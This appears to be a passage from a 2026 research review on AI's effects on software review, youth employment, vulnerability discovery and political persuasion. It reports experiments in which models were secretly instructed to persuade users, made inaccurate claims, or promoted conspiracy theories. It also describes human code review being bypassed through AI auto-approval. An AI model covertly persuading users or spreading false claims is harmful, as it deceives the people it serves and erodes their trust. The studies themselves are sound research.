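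OpenAI nevertheless expects research as a whole to speed up less than these figures suggest. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what agents produced in August. As agents take over other tasks, the work hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and limit the pace of research.

### How one slow stage limits the total

A software team might write 10 changes a week and have enough reviewers to check 12. If AI doubles the number of changes written to 20, the reviewers can still check only 12, so the team releases 20% more than before and the backlog of unreviewed changes grows by eight a week. Writing changes ten times faster would only make the backlog grow faster. To release more, the team has to add reviewers, spend less time on each review, or let software do some of the checking.

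In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that ordered its developers to double their output. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer did double, and AI came to write about 90% of them. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

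The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting. AI-written changes waited longer for review than the same author's other changes that month, after adjusting for size. Late in the study, the company began sending many changes through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up mainly by routing work around its human reviewers, who had not become faster.

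This did not produce an obvious surge in bad code. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers submitted 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts, which undo an earlier change, so the proportion reverted fell by about a fifth. That is only partly reassuring, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and people who approve changes without comment may notice fewer. The study also covers only one firm, whose management had demanded the increase, so it can't show how much developers would have produced with the same tools but without that demand.

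People seem to be reviewing a smaller share of code changes before they are merged. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, starting in early 2024. By the end of the period, at least 17% showed traces of AI use. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a small number of very productive people caused it. Among the heaviest automators ("fleet operators"), the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

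Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, including changes with no sign of AI. A reviewer with twice as much to read may well read all of it less carefully, so comparing AI-written code with human-written code could miss part of the harm.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that a person had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. AI-assisted changes from people with little stake in the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from the project's core members.

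Unlike these studies, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the code all the way to users. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and records of their use of AI tools. It matches developers who adopted a tool with similar developers and compares how the two groups' output changed. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

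The gain shrank at each later stage of development. According to MIT Sloan, developers who used the tools worked on 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap for the newest tools, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases, though lines of code are a poor measure of output. The comparison is not a randomised trial, and people may adopt a new tool just when they start a big project. That would exaggerate the effect on both coding and releases, but it wouldn't easily explain why the effect on coding is so much larger.

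Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can replace another. At zero, production needs both in fixed proportions, as a pair of shoes needs a left and a right, and high values mean that either will do. A standard formula with an elasticity of 0.25, giving both inputs equal weight for illustration, is:

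output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

AI effort and human effort both start at 1, which gives an output of 1. If AI effort rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human effort stays the same, output rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it only to 1.26. Larger gains require more human effort or a process that needs less of it. The elasticity describes how teams worked with the tools of the time, and it would change if a model could take over reviewing and releasing.

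Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. More releases therefore do not necessarily mean that people get more from software. New apps could still be better than the ones they replaced, or serve small groups well, and total use would not measure either benefit. But a forecast based on coding activity would have greatly overestimated the increase in releases and wrongly predicted an increase in use.

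### Employment and younger workers

A company whose programmers produce more can sell more software or employ fewer programmers, so the productivity studies don't show how jobs will change. Their results also differ on which programmers gain, and who gains affects how many beginners a company will want to hire.

The best early experiments were randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867 developers in all. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined their results and found that developers given an autocomplete tool completed 26% more tasks (95% interval roughly 6% to 46%), with larger gains for less experienced developers. But a later study in *Science* analysed more than 30 million Python contributions from about 160,000 developers and found that less experienced programmers used AI most, while the productivity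 gains went to experienced ones, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

The trials are stronger evidence about cause because they assigned the tool at random. The *Science* study covers far more people in their ordinary work, where tasks don't come well defined and programmers have to recognise bad suggestions. If its result holds for newer tools, employers have a reason to prefer experienced staff.

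In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly data on millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could do or help with. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Pay changed little, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer young people.

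Part of the 13% relative fall in young workers' employment could come from growth in the occupations least exposed to AI, such as care work, while employment in the most exposed ones shrank by less than 13%. The figure therefore does not mean that 13% of young workers lost their jobs to AI.

Young programmers in particular might also have struggled after 2022 for other reasons. Interest rates rose sharply, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive for employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for some of these factors by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes the effects of anything that affected all its staff equally. They also found the pattern outside technology companies.

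Comparing workers within a firm doesn't rule out every explanation other than AI. A firm facing higher interest rates might postpone its new software but keep its warehouse running, which would hurt young programmers more than young warehouse staff even if AI had no effect. The timing also counts slightly against AI as the cause, because employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI began to fall around the time ChatGPT appeared, when few employers had reorganised their work around it.

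By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbot use had no measurable effect on pay or hours in Denmark. The study surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects on pay and hours of more than about 2%.

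The two studies' findings could both be correct. A survey of workers can show what happens to employees who use chatbots, but it can't easily detect graduates whom nobody hired. If AI reduces employment mainly by reducing entry-level hiring, the early effects would appear in the American figures but hardly at all in an average over Danish workers. Danish labour law and the Danish economy could also explain some of the difference.

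It seems more likely than not that AI has had some effect on young workers in exposed jobs, but 13% overstates that effect unless the rival explanations contribute nothing. The payroll data stop in July 2025, when the best agent could complete almost none of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so they are a poor basis for estimating how the agents of late 2026 will affect hiring.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

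Security has the same problem as code review, but the stakes are higher. By mid-November 2026, public catalogues had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers were known to exploit stayed near 1.4%.

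Attackers exploited 1.4% of recorded flaws in both years, but the count more than doubled, from fewer than 700 to 1,400, as the total recorded rose to 100,000. The number exploited will probably rise further, because attackers have had little time to exploit the flaws that researchers recorded in the autumn.

The share of discovered flaws that attackers exploited held steady as discoveries rose. This suggests that many of the new flaws are useful to attackers, and that attackers can use more of them than they could a year earlier. If AI mostly turned up minor flaws that nobody would bother to attack, or if attackers had no more time and skill than before, the extra discoveries would have lowered the share. Better detection of attacks could produce the same figures, though.

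Most of the record number of flaws may have been in old code for years, so the record doesn't show that software got worse. Finding them improves security if somebody fixes them before an attacker finds them. A count of exploited flaws also doesn't measure damage, since one flaw may let criminals into a single company and another into a million home routers.

AI has sped up finding software flaws much more than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found. VulnCheck counted 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the others may be duplicates or may have been fixed without the ledger being updated, but the backlog is still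 large.

A large company can respond by assigning more people and models to the work. Krebs on Security reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any previous full year. But many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who have to confirm that each report is real, write a fix, and check that it doesn't break anything else. If they can handle 12 reports a week and receive 20, their backlog grows by eight a week.

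Publishing a fix for a software flaw helps attackers locate the flaw, because they can compare the old version of the program with the new one. Customers remain exposed until they install the fix. Models speed up defenders' search for flaws, but they can also speed up this comparison for attackers.

Defenders have a head start when the best models are available only through companies that can restrict access and watch for misuse. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, which people can run privately, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. A maintainer with 400 open reports who fixes 12 a week would need longer than that, nearly eight months, to clear them, even if no new ones arrived.

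## How persuasive models are in experiments

Researchers test persuasiveness on people, usually in survey experiments. For its study *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic tried having models score arguments instead, but the scores matched people's reactions poorly.

Most of these experiments follow the same design. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, often from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person to read a persuasive message, have a persuasive conversation, or join a control group, which might chat with a model about something unrelated to politics. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the average difference in final ratings between the persuasion groups and the control group, adjusted for people's starting opinions.

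Researchers need the control group because ratings drift even when nobody argues. If the average rises from 45 to 58 after a conversation and from 45 to 47 in the control group, the conversation's effect is 11 points, not 13. Adjusting for the first rating makes the estimate more precise. If the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variation in the second, so the experiment needs only about a third as many participants for the same precision. Even with this design, some participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly.

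Much of the evidence comes from an overlapping group of researchers around Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The "percentage points" in their papers are points on a 0–100 scale of agreement, not percentages of people.

### Single messages and model size

The early studies used single written messages. Anthropic had five Claude models and a group of paid participants write arguments of about 250 words on 28 subjects where few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument for it. Each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the previous one in the same size class. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable, did slightly worse than the human writers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

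In Anthropic's experiment, control participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their ratings. That doesn't show how much ratings of an unfamiliar policy would drift without a persuasive argument. The comparison between models is more reliable, because drift should affect every model's results about equally.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, measured the effect of model size more directly. They had 24 models write 720 messages on 10 American political issues and tested the messages in an experiment with 25,982 people. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points, and the effect rose by 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in size (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm). Going from 7 billion to 70 billion weights therefore adds as much as going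 from 70 billion to 700 billion. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion weights.

Larger models were probably more persuasive because they more reliably wrote coherent text, kept to the subject and argued for the assigned side. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for this, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The strongest models already had perfect scores on these criteria, so the researchers expected that making models even larger would add little persuasiveness, at least for single messages.

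### What makes a conversation more persuasive

In later experiments, the models held conversations with participants. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Nineteen models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. A conversation moved opinion more than a 200-word message by the same model, by 52% for GPT-4.5 and 41% for GPT-4o. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

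The researchers then varied the model, its training and its instructions to see what increased the effect:

| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion-scoring model: open-weight models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion-scoring model: commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
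| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from post-training. OpenAI doesn't publish what it changed, and nothing suggests it was trying to make the model more persuasive.

The persuasion-scoring model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. *Artificial Influence* (2023) had listed the ability to draft many replies and choose the best among AI's possible advantages over people, comparing it to choosing the best speech from a team of speechwriters. Selecting replies this way made a model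 with only 8 billion weights at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore do little to keep persuasive AI from people who would misuse it. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations, by contrast, produced no significant gain in persuasiveness.

Of the eight persuasion strategies the researchers wrote into the instructions, presenting facts and evidence worked best. The plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can" worked better than appealing to the participant's moral values or using deep canvassing, a method human campaigners use that relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

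Personalisation, a common worry since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, never added more than one point under any method. Smaller studies had already hinted at this. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant difference between GPT-4's tailored and generic messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from either tailoring or interaction. The much larger 2025 experiments confirmed the result on tailoring but not the one on interaction. However, the models in those experiments had only a participant's starting opinion, the reasons for it and at most nine further facts, such as age and party. An assistant that has talked to someone for a year has far more information, and the experiments can't show how much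 that would help.

### The cost in accuracy

The researchers also checked 466,769 claims the models made and rated 81% of them as accurate. The changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. When GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o reduced the share of accurate claims by about 13 percentage points.

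To estimate the largest effect these methods could achieve together, the researchers combined the best model, instructions and training. The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who had initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The combined version made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate. The average condition made 5.6, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

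False claims may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose, but it was no more persuasive. That test was weak because the share rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison of all the conditions gives better evidence. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may make false claims because it runs out of true ones.

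### Projecting the trend

The gain from training compute can be turned into a forecast:

effect = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute ÷ compute of the leading models in spring 2025)

If training compute keeps growing about 3.5-fold a year, the formula gives:

| Compute | Years needed | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 12.2 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 times | 5.5 | 15.4 |

Persuasiveness would rise by less than half in five and a half years, while a time horizon that doubled every seven months would grow nearly 700-fold. On this projection, forecasts that models will soon be irresistibly persuasive because they are improving exponentially at programming look badly wrong.

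The projection could easily be wrong too. Its slope comes mainly from models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, which isolates the effect of compute. Among commercial models, which differ in their post-training, the gain per tenfold increase in compute was only 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 1.9. A forecaster could use those figures to justify predicting almost no growth, or somewhat faster growth than the table shows.

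Extrapolating from compute is also a mistake if most of the improvement comes from elsewhere. According to the formula, a gain of 3.5 points requires about 160 times as much compute, or four years of growth in compute. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o produced the same gain in less than eight months. But that was a single update, and nobody knows how many more gains of that size are available.

The rating scale also limits how far people can move, since someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can move at most 10 points towards it. One conversation may stop moving people long before they reach the top of the scale.

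### Campaign advertisements and the differences between developers

Experiments by Chen and colleagues in 2026 offer one comparison for an effect of 10 points. They found that newer models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. The experiments measured the share of participants who supported a policy, so each point in their results is 1% of participants.

In August 2025, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition rate for state residents at public colleges by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 for the chatbots and 5.9 for an advertisement. The second comparison is less reliable, because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page and the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier experiment. The videos also lasted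 only 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words, so the chatbots may not have been more persuasive per minute of attention.

In November 2025 the researchers tested four newer models, each with two sets of instructions. A plain prompt told the model to persuade, and an information prompt, copied from the *Levers* experiments, told it to use facts and evidence:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
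|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude ranked first and Grok last on average across the two prompts, as in August. But GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with one prompt and the least persuasive with the other. The estimates in the table are quite uncertain, but the August experiment found a similar drop for GPT-4.1, so the pattern is probably real. A test with a single prompt could give a badly misleading ranking of developers. Sensitivity to prompts also makes forecasting harder, since a campaign that tries several prompts could make a model much more persuasive than a benchmark suggests.

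### Models against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who had good reason to be persuasive. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a model. The first three experiments were about 10 British policy questions and used the same 0–100 scale as the *Levers* experiments.

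| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The humans had generous conditions. The debaters chose the policy positions they thought they could argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research, and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did against AI. The best four could win between £250 and £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated individual effect larger than the models' average.

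Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model. Between 24% and 34% did after talking to a human, depending on which group the human belonged to.

The coaching let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. After eight hours of coaching, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

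Making the AI's replies shorter and slower made much more difference. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the models take about 92 seconds to write about 55 words, their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The test changed length and speed together, so its results don't separate their effects. They suggest that the models did not choose better arguments than the debaters, or not enough better to win at the same length and pace.

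In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers asked people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and Claude increased it by about 21p. Donations of real money are better evidence than stated opinions, but people may behave differently when asked for £20 a month.

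Most of the effect on opinion had disappeared when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on a new donation. Still, the models' remaining effect on opinion is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear, because it was measurable months later.

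The human persuaders were also strangers who could communicate only by text. A doctor writing to a patient, or a friend to a friend, might be more persuasive, but the experiments did not test this.

### Why large amounts of information persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues think the models were more persuasive than humans because they gave more information. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed models made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average effect. After adjusting for the number of claims in each conversation, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI.

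Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the models down lowered ratings of how strong the models' arguments were and how much participants had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well participants felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

The extra claims probably have diminishing value. In the *Levers* experiments each additional claim went with a gain of 0.3 points, so losing 25 claims should have cost the slowed models 7.5 points. It cost them 4.2. (The two projects may have counted claims slightly differently.)

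This is strong evidence that the volume of information matters, but it doesn't establish that the claims themselves persuade people. The 89% figure looks more impressive than it is because group averages hide most of the variation between individuals. Nobody has randomly varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. A long list of facts might persuade because one of them happens to suit the reader, or because its length makes the case look strong.

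Chen and colleagues, however, rated 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies and found that using sources and numbers had almost no association with changes of opinion. Urging the participant to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest association. This could be reverse causation, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has started to agree. The poor result for GPT-5 with the information prompt is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. Packing a conversation with facts seems to make many models more persuasive, but not all.

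People may also resist AI less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a model wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought a machine's opinion was fixed and not worth contesting. The questions were minor, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening, and people may defend their political views harder. Lower resistance could add to the effect of information, but it can't explain why the same models lost their lead when they slowed down.

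Confident language is a less promising explanation for the models' advantage. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) linked part of a model's advantage to words that express complete certainty, but in the 2026 experiments the models used fewer such words than their human opponents and still won.

If the models' main advantage is how much they write, that advantage may not grow much further. Six replies of 294 words take about seven minutes to read at an ordinary pace. A model that could write ten times as much would gain nothing unless people read faster or stayed longer. Future models could still become more persuasive by choosing better facts, but the tie with the coached debaters suggests that models were not yet far ahead at this.

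### Why an earlier review found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that models and humans were about equally persuasive. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

The review and the 2026 experiments conflict less than they seem to. The review's search ended in May 2025, and five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the 12 used single messages. A person can spend an hour writing a single message, and the reader sees about the same number of words from either source. If models' advantage comes from producing information quickly, most of it should disappear in that format, and the review's result is roughly what we would expect.

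Nearly half the participants came from the 2025 experiments by Chen, Kalla and others, in which an older Claude model was about as persuasive as a video. Newer models were more persuasive than a video in the same comparison.

Hölbling and colleagues also found that results varied widely between studies, so the average does not describe any particular situation very well. When they allowed for the model, the subject and the format together, single messages did worse than conversations by 0.49 standard deviations. That estimate is fragile because the analysis used five explanatory variables and only 12 results, but it agrees with the later experiments.

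### Whether the truth has an advantage

If people can recognise bad arguments, models should be able to persuade them of true claims more easily than false ones. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives arguments on both sides. Better tools for checking arguments ought to favour the truth, but a liar can choose whichever claim sounds best. One way to test this is to have a model argue for and against the same claim.

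Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check judged 91% of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 0–100 scale:

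| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

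Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about equally good at spreading and reducing false beliefs. Its standard safeguards made almost no difference, because it argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations. Participants also rated the model that misled them as more informative than the one that corrected them.

The truth may have had so little advantage because people cannot check 37 claims during a short chat. In the 2026 experiments with human experts, a persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had lied (r = 0.05).

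Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about 60%, without significantly weakening its arguments against them. A little under half of that reduction came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it started listing facts and ended up arguing against it. The rest came from weaker arguments. Some effect remained because a model can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which checking claims one at a time would not catch.

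GPT-5.2 behaved much the same way without any such instruction. When told to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Models from the other three developers, tested at the same time, mostly complied. Such safeguards are therefore possible, but they depend on the developer, and someone running an open-weight model can choose not to have them.

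The truth had some advantages. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Corrections also worked, with belief falling to about six points below its starting level after a second conversation in which participants learned that the model had misled them and its false claims were rebutted. This is a best case, because the correction came immediately and from the same source. People misled by a chatbot at home will usually get no correction.

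The largest difference was in what people were willing to say publicly. Costello and colleagues asked participants in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, that share rose by at most 8.8 points for any model, and the rise was not statistically significant. Nobody posted anything, but if people behave this way online, a chatbot could mislead many users without them repeating much of what it told them.

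## How much AI conversation changes opinion in a whole population

Most persuasion experiments pay people to sit through an argument. Velez and colleagues tested what a chatbot could do to people who were using it for their own purposes. In summer 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up to use a chatbot that the researchers had built. It ran mainly on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. From 5 August to 28 September, 3,160 of these people used it in one of three randomly chosen groups:

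| Group | People | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | A chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income |
| One open conversation | 632 | The chatbot without those instructions, then one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey |
| Control | 1,106 | The chatbot without those instructions, and no persuasion |

The secret instructions told the model to bring up basic income only when a conversation already touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or poverty, to make its case in a sentence or two, and to do this at most once per conversation. The chatbot argued against the policy with supporters and for it with opponents, so the researchers measured movement towards the chatbot's side.

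Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point in support for a monthly payment. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The effect may have been small because people seldom heard the argument, since the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Velez and colleagues checked how much this explains and found that being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only people who heard the argument, the effect on them was the group's average effect of 0.034 standard deviations divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

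Hearing the argument more often did not change opinions more either. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many chances each person would give the chatbot to make its argument. The top third by this prediction had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. The most likely reason is that each conversation contained so little persuasion. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, where they interrupted another topic, compared with 212 in the open one.

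Some participants noticed, and the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them (about 0.12 standard deviations each). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 each). But they sent about as many messages as the control group and trusted the chatbot about as much. A company that tried this would risk losing customers, though the experiment suggests it would lose them slowly.

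### What the experiment can and cannot rule out

The 95% interval for the covert effect runs from zero to 0.069 standard deviations, so these instructions, on this subject, are unlikely to have had even a fifth of the effect of an open conversation and may have had none. Dropouts probably don't explain this result, because 81% of each group answered the final survey.

A less cautious company could probably use a chatbot to shift opinion covertly by more than the 0.034 standard deviations found in the main experiment. The best evidence is the researchers' own pilot study. For nine days in July, they secretly instructed the chatbot either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account whenever the subject came up. The one-sided version could argue for as long as the subject lasted and steered web searches towards favourable sources. It shifted opinion by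 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect in the main experiment. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers had not registered the pilot's analysis in advance, measured opinion while the instruction was still running, and compared the argument with a balanced account rather than with no mention of the subject.

The experiment also did not test a model trained to persuade, though a company could train one. Participants had used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the persuasion began, so the experiment provides little evidence about an assistant that someone has relied on for years.

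Other features of the design probably made persuasion easier than it would be in an election. Few people hold firm views on basic income. The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, and in September they added news stories and conversation starters chosen to create openings for the argument. They had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the effect was so small. As a result, the experiment can't show how long either kind of persuasion lasted.

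### How many people will talk politics with a chatbot

Chen and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's social networks to recruit people for political conversations with their persuasive bot. One advertisement, which offered $1 for a chat, reached 8,253 users. It led to 73 conversations (0.9%) in which the user wrote at least two messages and another 29 in which the user wrote only one. The advertisement came from a university, and people may be even less willing to answer a political campaign.

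Text messages did no better in the 2026 midterm elections. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign whose chatbot got replies from 1.7% of the voters it texted. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 0.2–0.3% of everyone it texted. Campaigns also use AI texting to hear from more voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, so not every such message is an attempt to persuade.

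Uptake is much higher when the voter starts the conversation. AP-NORC, a polling partnership, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 21% of US adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. The figure depends heavily on the question's wording. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of adults had used AI for election information. Even the highest figure may leave out people who only read the AI summary above their search results, and 65% of Americans say they see such summaries at least sometimes.

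Elections are a very small part of what people discuss with chatbots. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. This is compatible with the surveys, because they count people rather than conversations. A person who has 200 conversations in an autumn and asks about the election in one of them counts as a user in a survey, though only 0.5% of their conversations concern the election.

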